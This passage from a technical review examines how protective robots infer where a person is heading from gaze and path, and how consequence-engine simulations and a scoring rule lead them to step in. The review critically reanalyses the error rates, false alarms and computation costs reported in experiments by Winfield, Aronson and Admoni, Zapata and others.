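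The observers were wrong 6% of the time when the man's gaze was hidden and 1% of the time when it was visible, but this is a difference of only a few mistakes, about six compared with one. The conditions also differed in more than gaze. The scarf was meant to conceal the direction of the man's head, and in the hidden condition he walked slowly and kept his head in line with his body, whereas in the visible condition he moved naturally. The visible condition also seems to have come second, so practice may have contributed to the lower error rate.

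Visible gaze made the observers more accurate, but it didn't make them quicker on average. They decided at a distance of 3.9 m when the man's gaze was visible and 3.8 m when it was hidden, a little under four seconds before he arrived in either case. Their timing varied more when they could see his gaze, and several decisions came very early. Those early decisions would be valuable to a robot that has to cross a room to help, but it couldn't count on them.

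Basili and colleagues then replaced the man with a wheeled robot and recruited eight new observers, who were wrong 19% of the time. The robot followed paths recorded from the man, at about half his speed, and had no head or eyes. Basili and colleagues reject missing gaze as the explanation for the errors, since observers did much better with a man whose gaze they couldn't see. They suspect other differences, such as speed and appearance. The new observers also decided at the same distance as the earlier observers, although they could have waited for more evidence, and apparently didn't notice that they were making more mistakes.

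In the Munich experiment, people watched the robot, and the experiment didn't test assistance or protection. But it suggests that people can read a person's goal more easily than a robot's, at least when the robot has no head. A proxy human might therefore be harder to read than a real one if the experimenters didn't give it such an obvious cue.

### When gaze misleads

Aronson and Admoni tested a robot that used its inferences about people's goals to assist them. Twelve people at home used a joystick to control a robot arm in a laboratory, which they watched on a live video feed. They had to pick up one of two cups, and the arm helped by moving towards the cup its software inferred they wanted. A screen-mounted eye tracker recorded their gaze.

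The joystick could control only part of the arm's motion at a time. People usually began by moving the arm forward and levelling the gripper, which they would have done for either cup, so their early joystick input didn't show which one they wanted. If the software could infer their choice from their gaze, it could already start moving the arm sideways and turning the gripper to match that cup's handle.

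The software used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each cup after every joystick movement, assuming that people mostly make movements that serve their goal. For gaze, it worked out which object the person was looking at and then applied a statistical model trained on recordings of a similar task. The model had picked the right goal 57.8% of the time in that sort of task, compared with 33% for guessing. Each participant did four trials with help based on the joystick, four based on gaze and four based on both.

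The probability from the joystick climbed smoothly during a trial, while the probability from gaze stayed near 0.5 until the person first looked at one of the cups, then usually jumped almost to 1. Of the 47 trials that used both cues, gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds in 21, later in 9 and not at all in 17. The trials with an early prediction were shorter than those that used the joystick alone, and people used the joystick for less of the time.

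Gaze can reveal a goal earlier than the movements that carry it out. But Aronson and Admoni selected the trials with early gaze at the right cup afterwards, and people who looked at the right cup early may also have been more decisive. Across all trials, using both cues was no better than using the joystick alone, and using gaze alone took the longest.

One reason is that people often don't look at their goal. In 33 of the 95 trials that used gaze, the person never looked directly at either cup. People remembered where the cups were from earlier trials, used peripheral vision and spent much of their time watching the arm. A worker who knows her workshop could likewise walk to a machine without looking directly at it. The smallest-angle rule would still pick a goal based on whatever she happened to be facing.

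Glancing at the wrong object caused more trouble than not glancing at all. When the assistance relied on gaze alone and someone glanced at the wrong cup, the robot arm moved towards it. The person then tried to steer the arm away and watched both it and the wrong cup to avoid a collision, which the software counted as further evidence that the person wanted that cup. One participant compared this to "trying to hold onto a slimy eel". Even pushing the joystick fully towards the other cup didn't fix the problem.

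A protective robot could fall into a similar loop. If it wrongly infers that a woman is going to table A, it steps between her and the table. She looks at the robot, which is now in roughly the same direction as A, so the angle between her gaze and A shrinks. The robot then treats the smaller angle as evidence that she is going to A, even though its own movement drew her gaze.

When a person looks around a room for a screwdriver, the smallest-angle rule selects each candidate goal in turn as her gaze passes it. A robot that replans once a second might set off to intercept her, turn back and set off again while she is standing still. The NAO avoids this by considering interception points only when the proxy human is moving, but the problem can still occur when people search while walking.

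Goals are hardest to infer from gaze when a person looks at the hazard itself. Aronson and Admoni point out that people may look at an object because it is their goal or because it is in their way, and that gaze alone does little to distinguish the two. If an open hatch lies beside the route to a door, a robot might list both as possible goals. A careful walker looks at the hatch to avoid it, while a careless one watches the door and steps into the hatch. The smallest-angle rule would send the robot to block the careful walker instead of the careless one.

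Bayes' rule doesn't by itself stop a robot from mistaking a glance for a goal. If the likelihoods are based on the assumption that people look at things only because they want to reach them, the robot will still draw the wrong conclusion and will assign it a probability. The likelihoods for a person heading to a door would have to include how people look at a hatch as they walk past it, and someone would have to measure that.

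### Recent systems that follow gaze

Two systems from 2026, both tested on assisting people, combine gaze with speech and with video from the person's point of view. They pass all three to a large model that interprets images and language.

*EDITH* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) describes a two-armed robot that receives video, gaze and speech from a person's smart glasses. The person might point at three muffins and ask for "this muffin, this muffin, and this muffin". One model works out what she wants and, for each request, picks the video frame that shows it most clearly and includes a mark where she was looking. A second model uses that frame and a written instruction to move the arms. The other tasks were sorting tumblers into baskets and passing tools to someone assembling a stand. Four people each ran 12 trials per task.

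EDITH completed 48.6% of the trials, against less than 7% for robots that received only the words. This comparison overstates EDITH's advantage because the words were deliberately vague. A language-only robot given full descriptions of the objects succeeded 38.9% of the time, about ten percentage points less than EDITH. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of gaze, because people pointed in two of the three tasks, the glasses filmed their hands, and Lee and colleagues didn't test a version with the video but without the gaze.

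For comparison, they adapted an earlier system that uses a fixed rule, taking the target to be whatever the person's gaze settles on while she says a word like "this". When people asked for several muffins in a row, they were often looking at the next muffin by the time they named the current one, so the rule picked the wrong object. When they also kept checking a phone, the rule's success rate fell from 22.9% to 12.5%. EDITH did no worse when people checked the phone than when they didn't.

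Similarly, a walker about to put down a box at B may already be looking at A, where she is going next. The smallest-angle rule would stop treating B as her goal as soon as her gaze moved, even if B was the dangerous table and she was two steps from it.

In *HEIR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much gaze contributes. They recorded 17 people asking a robot for help in a staged room with home, kitchen and office scenes. A separate operator, who could see the whole scene, carried out each request by remote control.

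The recordings contain 1,836 requests over 38.56 hours. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, so a model can use the spoken request, with or without the measured gaze, to try to infer what the person wanted.

One of the scores is the percentage of requested objects for which the model gives an acceptable location. Zhang and colleagues compared four models with five sets of inputs:

| Input to the model | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | InternVL3.5-38B |
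|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 20.5% | 22.1% | 18.6% | 30.5% |
| Words and the robot's cameras | 54.9% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| The same, plus the person's view | 71.1% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 56.2% |
| The same, plus a mark at the centre of her view | 71.4% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 57.0% |
| The same, with her measured gaze as the mark | 77.7% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 58.8% |

Adding measured gaze to the two views improved every model by 2.6 to 12.1 points. Gaze helped less with predicting the sequence of movements that the request would require, adding about six points for Gemma and Qwen, half a point for Muse-Glimmer and nothing for InternVL. This is consistent with gaze mostly revealing which object a person means.

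These are good controlled comparisons, but the conditions favoured gaze. Under the collection protocol, participants looked towards the relevant objects and places while they made their requests, so gaze was a partly reliable cue by design, even though their eyes were freer than the proxy human's head. The comparisons also used recordings. When Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system on a real robot, it completed 5 of 27 requests, which they attribute to errors that built up across perception, planning and movement. They didn't repeat those trials without gaze, apart from a few illustrative cases. In one, a person asked for the doll on the sofa when there was another doll on a cabinet. The model chose the sofa in four of six attempts without gaze, and consistently with it.

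Results from studies of robots that assist people apply only partly to robots that protect them. Someone asking for a muffin wants the robot to understand her, so she looks, points and speaks for its benefit, and can ask again if it brings the wrong one, whereas someone walking into danger may not know the robot is there. Assistance studies also measure success at tasks people wanted done. They don't measure how often a robot would wrongly attribute a dangerous goal to someone, and a protective robot that often made this mistake would keep getting in people's way.

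### Eyes, head or direction of movement

The mark at the centre of the view also allows a rough comparison between eye and head tracking, because the camera is on the glasses and the centre of its picture is approximately where the head is pointing. Measured gaze scored between 1.8 and 9.2 points higher than the mark. Head direction is therefore a usable substitute for gaze, but the eyes add some information.

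Cheng, Hindriks and Belopolsky (2026), in *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras*, call head direction an unreliable guide to gaze because people can look elsewhere without moving their heads. Tracking glasses avoid this problem but usually need calibration and a willing wearer, which rules out most passers-by. The alternative is to estimate gaze from an ordinary camera image of the face. The model Cheng and colleagues used has an average error of 10.41 degrees on a standard set of test images, which shifts the estimated point of gaze by about 18 cm for every metre between the person and the object.

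Cheng and colleagues tested gaze estimation with a Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest. Five people sat about a metre away and stared at either the robot's face or the tablet. The estimates fell in the correct region only about half the time for the face and 40% of the time for the tablet. By averaging the estimates over about a second, they still detected 77.6% of the moments when a reader had finished a page. The results show how much noise a robot would have to deal with at close range, though page turning doesn't test safety and hardly tests goal inference.

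Errors in estimating gaze matter more when the person is farther from the possible goals. Suppose two tables are 1.5 m apart and a person is walking towards the midpoint between them. From 6 m away, the tables are about 14 degrees apart, so an error of just over 7 degrees is enough for the robot to mistake one for the other. From 1.5 m away, they are 53 degrees apart and the same error hardly matters. The robot's inference is therefore least reliable early in the approach, when it has the most time to act.

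In the muffin task, the success rate fell by 41.7 percentage points when Lee and colleagues replaced the video from the glasses with video from the robot's own camera. The person's finger lined up with one muffin from her position, but from the robot's it could have been pointing at several. A protective robot without access to anyone's glasses would have to work from its own viewpoint, and it couldn't see the person's eyes if it were behind her.

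Direction of movement is easier to measure than gaze. Overhead cameras or a laser scanner can follow a walker from any side, and a passing glance doesn't change her path. It can also be very informative. The Munich observers were right about 94% of the time when the man's gaze was hidden and they had little except his body and path to go on. Aronson and Admoni cite Razin and Feigh's analysis of people operating a robot, in which the robot's motion predicted the task better than gaze did, and adding gaze brought no overall improvement. But a walker has to start moving before a robot can infer anything from her path, and a detour around a chair can point her at the wrong table for a few steps.

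A robot can use both cues. Aronson and Admoni multiply each goal's probabilities based on the two cues, then rescale the results so that they add to 1. Suppose A has a probability of 0.80 based on the walker's gaze, but only 0.10 based on her path, because she is moving towards B. The products are 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B, so A's combined probability is about 0.31. The formula assumes equal priors and that the cues are independent once the goal is fixed. Independence is doubtful for walkers, who tend to face the way they are going, so a robot that multiplied the two probabilities would often count the same evidence twice.

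Aronson and Admoni suggest combining gaze and movement differently, by using gaze for the first prediction and dropping it as soon as the person's movements distinguish between the goals. This would suit a rescue robot. The robot could move closer after the person's early look towards the dangerous table, then wait for her path to confirm the goal before stepping in front of her.

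## Predicting consequences by internal simulation

After a robot infers that a person is walking to table A, it must work out whether she will come to harm and whether it could help. The robots described so far do this by running an internal simulation of each behavioural alternative and comparing the results.

### The loop

Ordinary robot simulators already contain models of the world and the robot's body, and a copy of the robot's controller. *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) lists what else a simulator needs for a robot to use it while moving. It must be able to start from the present situation, with every object where the robot's sensors place it. It must run one action for a fixed period of simulated time, then reset to the same starting state and run the next. It must also record how each run ended, including at least how far the robot moved and whether anything collided.

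The robot then chooses an action and repeats the process with new sensor data. The NAO did this about once a second, and the 2014 wheeled robot twice a second.

The NAO's simulation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the proxy human is 2 m from table A and walking towards it at 0.03 m/s. One alternative is for the robot to move to a point on the path 1.2 m ahead of the proxy human. The robot is also 1.2 m from that point, off to one side, so at 0.08 m/s it gets there in 15 seconds. By then the proxy human has walked 0.45 m and is 0.75 m from the robot. It walks another 0.25 m and stops 1.3 m from the table, because it is now 0.5 m from the robot. If the robot carries on to table B instead, nothing stops the proxy human and it reaches A. The ethical layer therefore receives a final distance from danger of 1.3 m if the robot moves into the path and 0 m if it goes to B.

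### Stored outcomes and levels of detail

A robot can also predict by association, which means storing the outcomes that follow its actions and looking them up. Vanderelst and Winfield give the example of a table that lists the consequences of delivering a package to each room. The robot can also store outcomes in a neural network, like the one Ziemke and colleagues used to predict how a robot's sensor readings would change after an action.

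Looking up a stored answer is usually faster than running a simulation, but a protective robot has trouble getting answers to store. Winfield uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between Skinnerian creatures, which learn by physically trying out actions, and Popperian creatures, which test actions in an internal model and discard the bad ones. A robot can't ethically learn by trial and error which of its actions let people fall into holes. Engineers could instead list every hazard in advance, which is the usual method in safety engineering. Winfield argues that simulation makes an exhaustive list unnecessary because the robot works out the hazards as it meets them. This is true only of hazards that the robot can perceive and the simulator can reproduce. If the simulator has no model of slipping, it will predict that a person can walk safely across a wet floor.

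Some recent designs still rely on associations or stored rules. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) proposes that humanoid robots in factories estimate the probability of an accident from a sequence of warning signs, with a formula in which risk builds up and fades. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) uses rules about combinations of a situation and an intended action. For example, a fragile object on a counter is safe until the robot plans to wipe the counter. The robot should then move the object first instead of giving up the task. Checks like these can flag a danger, but by themselves they don't predict where a walker will be in ten seconds or whether standing in her way would help.

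Predictions also differ in fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce the real situation. The NAO's simulation has low fidelity because it moves both robots in straight lines at steady speeds. A high-fidelity simulation would include physics, sensors and joints, but it can be far too slow. On a laptop, the wheeled robot's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so looking ten seconds ahead took a sixtieth of a second. Winfield contrasts this with the ECCE-Robot, a humanoid modelled closely on human anatomy, whose simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. Looking ten seconds ahead would take it 40 seconds, too long to prevent an accident within those ten seconds.

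Winfield suggests a simulator that adjusts its level of detail to the hazard. But extra detail about the robot's joints adds little if the simulated person still walks in a straight line. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that a high-fidelity simulation might need a sophisticated model of human behaviour, and they think a general one would be very hard to build.

### Rescuing one proxy human, then two

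Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, introduce the consequence engine with an imaginary scene in which a robot and a person are approaching a hole. The engine simulates each of the robot's four possible actions and rates the danger to the robot and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
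| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If every action left the person equally safe, the robot would choose an action that was safe for itself. Here, turning right is safest for her, so the robot does that even though it leads to a minor collision.

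For the real experiments, Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 m. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. The robot with the consequence engine had the hole's location, but the proxy human didn't and drove straight towards it. The proxy human swerved when its infrared sensors detected an obstacle, so the robot could keep it out of the hole by moving into its path.

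The engine had half a second for each cycle. Running at 600 times real time, it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to look ten seconds ahead for about 30 alternatives. Winfield and colleagues therefore gave the robot a grid of 30 possible destinations around the hole and the robot's goal. Destinations closer to the goal scored higher. When the simulation predicted danger for a proxy human, a second, stronger term in the score favoured destinations that would bring the robot towards the proxy.

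In the first trial the robot was alone, and it steered around the hole every time. In the second, it intercepted the one proxy human in every run before continuing to its goal. The engine simulated the proxy human as continuing in a straight line at the same speed, which wasn't quite accurate. The error had little effect because each cycle started again from the measured positions, and what remained of it shrank as the two robots got closer.

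The third trial added a second proxy human. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and pointed towards it. In 33 runs, the robot rescued only one proxy 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (Winfield, *Experiments designing an ethical robot*, Robohub, 2014). It therefore rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

In the runs where the robot saved neither proxy human, it had enough time to save one of them. Winfield and colleagues explain that the engine favoured neither, so the robot tried to rescue both at once. In the videos, it started towards one, almost immediately detected the danger to the other and turned, which Winfield calls dithering. The engine kept no memory from one cycle to the next, so having already set off towards one proxy human did not make the robot more likely to continue. By the time the engine favoured one, both were out of reach.

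Most of the successes came from random variation in the robots' starting positions and times, which sometimes led the engine to predict danger for one proxy human first. The robot rescued that one, which left it in the same situation as in the second trial. If there was enough time left, it rescued the other as well. The 58% figure therefore mostly measures how often chance broke the symmetry of this particular set-up. It would probably have been higher if the proxy humans had arrived a few seconds apart.

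Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing which of the two to save, because they thought ethicists should decide. The robot could still have avoided many of these failures, in which it saved nobody, by picking one at random and sticking with it. The NAO's software later included a margin between the best and second-best scores to prevent needless switching.

Sometimes nothing the robot could do would prevent harm. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, looked for such cases in their small grid version of this scene, where each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They couldn't prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person, and the robot could only move in straight lines. They did prove that a person never fell in if the robot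 had detected the danger and had a safe path to that person.

The robot's position in those cases depended on its own goal. It could detect danger only after a person had moved, and its first move always took it to a far corner, the safe point closest to its goal. The consequence engine compared the actions available from the robot's current position, but didn't evaluate whether the robot should wait somewhere more useful in case someone needed help.

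### A hazard the person can't see

In all these experiments, the programmers told the robot which place was dangerous. Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, built a robot that finds the danger by simulation. In their main test scene, a person is crossing a room to a couch, and a ball is on the floor in the way. She might not see the ball and could trip over it, although neither the ball nor the couch is dangerous in itself.

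Their robot, Shadow, has four wheels, a 360-degree camera and a laser scanner. One neural network recognises the objects around it, and another estimates which way a person is facing. Its only action in these experiments is to drive to an object it can see. It has no loudspeaker, so it can't call out a warning.

The first of two algorithms looks for dangerous intentions, which here means pairing a person with an object she might walk to:

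1. List the objects in the person's field of view and treat each one as a possible target.
2. For each target, take several vertical gaze angles, spread evenly over the normal human range. The robot can't tell from where it is how far up or down she is looking.
3. For each combination, plan a path to the target on a map that contains only the objects she could see at that angle.
4. Move a simulated person along that path in the full scene, and mark the intention as dangerous if she hits something.

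If the simulated person is looking down, the ball is on her map and her path curves around it. If she is looking straight ahead, the ball isn't on her map, so her path goes through it and the simulation detects a collision. The robot plans her path with its own route planner and simulates her following it with a copy of its own controller, so the method depends on the like-me assumption. But her incomplete map is a simple stand-in for the false belief that the floor is clear, and the NAO's model of the proxy human had no equivalent.

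The second algorithm searches for a move that would prevent the collision. For each dangerous intention, the robot places a simulated copy of itself at each object it can see and plans the person's path again. She can see the robot even when the ball is too small for her to see, so her new path may curve around the robot and miss the ball. If the collision disappears, the robot drives to that object.

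Shadow's intervention is gentler than the NAO's. The NAO stopped the proxy human from reaching its goal, whereas Shadow redirects the person, who can still reach the couch by another route. This works because the hazard is on her way to the couch. If the couch itself were dangerous, a detour would only delay her.

### How well Shadow did

Zapata and colleagues first ran the scene 180 times in a simulated world, varying the positions of the robot, the ball and the person. The person always walked straight to the couch at 0.5 m/s. They discarded 13 runs in which the robot detected no intention. The robot correctly judged whether the person was in danger in 79.64% of the remaining 167 runs.

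Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.61. Its recall, the share of real dangers that it detected, was 1.0. Zapata and colleagues report percentages, which match the following counts:

| | Robot detected a danger | Robot detected no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Person was in danger | 54 | 0 |
| Person was safe | 34 | 79 |

Perfect recall is a good result for a safety system, but it excludes the 13 discarded runs, in which the robot detected no intention and so couldn't protect anyone. In the worst case, if the person was in danger in all 13, the robot detected 54 of 67 dangers, or about 81%. It found an action that would prevent the collision in 85.18% of the detected cases, which corresponds to 46 of the 54. In the other eight, it predicted the collision but found no way to prevent it.

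The reported false alarm rate of 20.35% understates the problem because it is a share of all 167 runs, including those in which the person was in danger. The robot raised a false alarm in 34 of the 113 runs in which the person was safe, or 30%. About a third of the test runs were dangerous, but the proportion would be much lower in a real home. If one crossing in 100 were dangerous and the robot made errors at the same rates, 1,000 crossings would produce 10 correct alarms and about 298 false ones. Zapata and colleagues mainly blame the false alarms on noise in the laser scanner's distance measurements and inaccurate sizes for the simulated person and obstacles. Better measurements could therefore reduce false alarms.

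Winfield argued in 2014 that adding an internal simulation can't make a robot less safe. If the simulation wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is only too cautious. If it wrongly accepts a dangerous action, the robot does what it might have done anyway. The argument assumes that the simulation only removes actions and that some safe action always remains. It doesn't apply to a robot that starts a rescue because of a prediction, since a false alarm can send it into the path of someone who was in no danger.

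An average of 747 milliseconds (standard deviation 310 milliseconds) passed between detecting a possible collision and choosing an action to prevent it. The simulated person walked about 37 cm in that time, and the robot then still had to drive to its destination.

In a second experiment, six people who knew nothing about the project used a joystick to steer the simulated person to the couch. They saw the room through a virtual camera angled so that they couldn't see the ball. All six steered around the ball after the robot moved into view. This supports the central prediction that people will go around a robot in their way, although Zapata and colleagues report no comparison runs without the robot.

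The third experiment used the real robot. Five people crossed a room to a chair while reading a sheet of paper, with a backpack on the floor in their way. Zapata and colleagues had replaced the ball with a backpack because the robot recognised it more reliably. They told the walkers to ignore the backpack but didn't mention what the robot would do. In all five trials, the robot detected the walker and moved close to the backpack in time. The walkers showed varying degrees of surprise, then continued to the chair.

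These trials show that the method can run on a real robot with its own sensors, which the NAO and e-puck experiments did not show. They give little evidence of how often it would prevent accidents, because there were only five trials, each with one person and one obstacle, and the walkers had been told to ignore the backpack. Zapata and colleagues also assumed that people always take the risky path, so they didn't test whether the robot could tell a walker who had seen the obstacle from one who hadn't.

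### Counting the simulations

The first algorithm uses nested loops, so the number of simulations is the numbers of people, objects, actions and gaze samples multiplied together. The second adds a simulation for every combination of dangerous intention, robot action and object. The table compares a bare room with a busy living room, using invented but plausible numbers. The times assume a sixtieth of a second per simulation, as on the e-pucks' laptop.

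| | Bare room | Living room |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 |
| Objects | 2 | 10 |
| Possible actions for each person | 1 | 4 |
| Gaze samples | 3 | 5 |
| Simulations to find dangers | 6 | 600 |
| Dangerous intentions found | 1 | 20 |
| Possible actions for the robot | 1 | 4 |
| Simulations to find remedies | 2 | 800 |
| Total | 8 | 1,400 |
| Time needed | 0.13 seconds | 23 seconds |

In 23 seconds, a person walking at 0.5 m/s covers more than 11 m, so she would have crossed the living room before the robot finished. The running time is proportional to the product of the loop sizes, so doubling all four numbers in the first algorithm makes it 16 times slower. Zapata and colleagues call this growth exponential, though strictly it is not. It would become exponential if the robot also considered how people affect one another. Each of the three people in the living room has 200 combinations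 of object, action and gaze, which makes 8 million joint combinations.

Considering sequences of actions also multiplies the number of simulations needed. The e-puck simulated each of its 30 alternatives as if it would continue that action for the full ten seconds. If it had also considered switching actions once, it would have had 900 sequences to simulate, but it could simulate only 30. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) describe this as an exploding search tree in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* and leave the problem unsolved.

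### Pruning the search

Pruning means skipping simulations that are unlikely to matter. In their experiments, Zapata and colleagues already discarded any move that the robot couldn't complete before the predicted collision. They propose several further savings:

- The robot could limit how many people it considers, for example by ignoring those who are far away.
- It could stop searching as soon as it finds an action that removes the danger.
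- It could start with the most likely intentions, using what it has learned about a person's habits, and with the actions that best suit the objects involved.

Stopping at the first action that works saves time, but a later one might have startled the person less. Simulating the person's habitual goals first carries the same risk as a prior based on habits, because a robot that runs out of time will have skipped the unusual ones. The order should therefore depend on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

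A robot could use a fast estimate of the person's goal to choose which two or three targets to simulate first. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that combines head orientation, hand orientation and hand movement to predict which object someone is reaching for. It takes 2.69 milliseconds on average, less than a single run of the e-pucks' simulator. However, reaching for an object at a table is a different task from walking across a room.

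Blum and colleagues tested two other ways to reduce computation, using a robot that protected itself. An e-puck had to drive down a corridor among five others that moved at random, while keeping at least 22 cm away from them. It ignored destinations and robots outside an area of attention around itself, which cut the average number of simulations to about nine per cycle. It also varied how far ahead it simulated, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an alternative appeared safe, the engine simulated 50% further ahead next time, but if it appeared dangerous, the engine shortened the look-ahead by 20% and immediately reran the simulation.

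Looking further ahead isn't always better. Prediction errors grow with time, and a robot that looks far enough ahead will predict that almost every action eventually leads to danger, which would leave it unable to move. A protective robot with the same fault would keep interrupting people to prevent accidents that were never going to happen.

In 54 real runs, the robot with the consequence engine was too close to another robot 2.0% of the time. In another 54 runs from the same starting positions, a robot that only reacted to its infrared sensors was too close 25.2% of the time. The robot with the consequence engine took an average of 31.6 seconds to reach the end of the corridor, while the reactive robot took 19.6 seconds.

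These shortcuts would need to change before a robot could use them to protect other people. An area of attention centred on the robot makes sense when the robot is protecting itself, because only nearby objects can hit it. A person in danger may be on the other side of the room, so a rescue robot would need an area around each person as well. Shortening the look-ahead is also riskier, because a robot can often avoid a collision at the last moment but may need most of those ten seconds to reach someone else.

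### Newer models of people and homes

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly extends parts of the loop, especially the model of the person. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) describes research by He and colleagues that treats a person's goals and beliefs as hidden variables, which the robot continuously estimates from her actions. Shadow, by contrast, tries every gaze angle because it has no estimate of what the person has seen. If a robot had watched her look down at the ball a moment earlier, it could skip the simulations in which she doesn't know the ball is there. That would save time and could prevent some unnecessary interventions.

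*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a large language model to simulate a member of a household whose robot sometimes acts without being asked. In one example, the robot has moved a laptop to the sofa, but the person was planning to put it on the desk. The model predicts whether she will move it back, leave it or change her plans, and gives a one-sentence reason. A route planner can predict that someone will walk around a robot, but not that she will undo what it did. But the model in the example receives a complete list of her planned actions for the next two hours, most of which a real robot would have to guess. A large language model would also usually need much longer than a sixtieth of a second to answer, so a robot could use it to evaluate only a few alternatives.

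*Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) tests software for caregiving tasks with five robot arms in 130 simulated households, 30 of them equipped for people who need assistance. The software has to identify how the furniture and the robot's own body restrict its movements, and a task counts as a success only if the robot completes it without a collision. Zapata and colleagues varied the positions of three things in one simulated room, so testing on a similar scale to the caregiving study would be a useful next step for a robot like Shadow. But the caregiving tests cover harm that the robot's own movements might cause, not accidents that a person is about to have by herself.

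A more detailed model of a person also gives the robot more to get wrong. In a 2025 paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang studied robots that model how willing a person is to take risks. In simulations and in studies with people, a robot with the wrong model performed much worse and was much less trustworthy. They recommend that robots plan for the possibility that their model is wrong. For Shadow, that could mean checking that a move is still safe if the person has already seen the ball and is about to step around it.

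## Ranking outcomes: the evaluation rule

In a talk, Winfield (2025) described an ethical robot as one that can predict the consequences of its own and others' actions and has a hard-wired ethical rule. Internal simulation supplies the predictions, and an evaluation rule, which is a formula or ordering, uses them to rank the robot's possible actions. The NAO robot's rule is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows some odd behaviour that the experiments didn't reveal.

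### From distance to score

For each behavioural alternative, the ethical layer takes d, the predicted final distance in metres between the proxy human and the dangerous table. It then calculates a safety score:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

The robot gets its own score from the same formula, based on its own predicted distance.

| Predicted final distance from the hazard | Score |
|---|---|
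| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.5 m | 0.92 |
| 1 m | 0.999 |

The score reaches one half at 0.25 m, and the constant 10 makes the curve steep, so nearly all of the change happens within about 70 cm of the table. Vanderelst and Winfield chose both constants arbitrarily and report that other values gave qualitatively similar results. The layer treats the proxy human as safe if its score is above 0.75, which corresponds to a final position more than 36 cm from the table.

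Both robots stop 0.5 m short of their goals, so a proxy human that walked to the dangerous table would finish with a score of 0.92. If the layer had used that position, it would never have found the proxy human in danger. The simulation instead places the proxy human at the table, unless it predicts that the robot will stop the proxy human on the way.

The formula measures distance but not the severity of harm, so a hot stove and an open lift shaft get the same score at the same distance. It also uses only the end point of the walk, so someone who walked right over a hazard to reach a safe table 2 m beyond it would score 1.00. This didn't matter in the arena, where the only hazards were the tables, but the rule would not account for a ball lying on the way to a couch.

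An evaluation rule can use other measures. Vanderelst and Winfield say that to apply their design elsewhere, engineers must be able to calculate how desirable an action is from its predicted outcome, and the robot must be able to predict that outcome well enough. They think a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine, an example from Anderson and Anderson, could meet both conditions. It would keep reminding her as long as the expected benefit of the medicine, or the expected harm of missing it, was above a threshold. A health worker or a database would supply those estimates, so the robot wouldn't need to simulate the patient's body.

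### The four experiments

The preprint combines the two scores as follows:

- If the proxy human hasn't given an order and would be safe, the total is the proxy human's score plus the robot's score.
- In every other case, the total is the proxy human's score alone.

The layer calculates a total for each alternative and subtracts the lowest from the highest. If the difference is more than 0.2, it sends the robot to the alternative with the highest total. Otherwise the robot keeps its current goal.

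The first experiment tested self-preservation. The proxy human stood still and gave no order while the robot was on its way to B, the dangerous table. Suppose the tables are 2 m apart and the proxy human is at least 1 m from B, so its score is 1.00 whatever the robot does. The total is 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 for going to A and 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08 for going to B. The difference is 0.92, so the layer overrides the robot's goal. In the trials, the robot turned away from B and walked to A.

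In the second experiment, the proxy human ordered the robot to go to B. The robot's own score no longer counts, so both alternatives have a total of 1.00 and the difference is 0. The layer therefore doesn't intervene, and the robot walked to the dangerous table as ordered. It did so because the order had already replaced its goal, not because the layer made it obey. The layer would also have stayed inactive if a fault in the controller had sent the robot to A. In the journal version, Vanderelst and Winfield add obedience to the calculation, with a value of +1 for carrying out an order and −1 for disregarding it.

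The third and fourth experiments tested rescue. For example, a proxy human might be 2 m from A, now the dangerous table, and walking towards it. The robot can carry on to B, go to A itself, or stand on the proxy human's path 0.8 m from A. The proxy human will stop 0.5 m from the robot if the robot is in its way.

| Robot goes to | Proxy human's distance from A | Proxy human's score | Robot's distance from A | Robot's score | Total without an order | Total with an order |
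|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 m | 0.08 | 2 m | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A | 0.5 m | 0.92 | 0 m | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| The path | 1.3 m | 1.00 | 0.8 m | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

In the third experiment, the robot had no order to follow. Standing on the path had the highest total, so the layer sent the robot there. If the robot couldn't reach that point in time, the next best choice would be to stand at the dangerous table, because 1.00 is far more than 0.08. The rule would therefore put the robot at risk to save the proxy human, as the First Law requires. In the trials, the robot got closer to the danger than the proxy human did.

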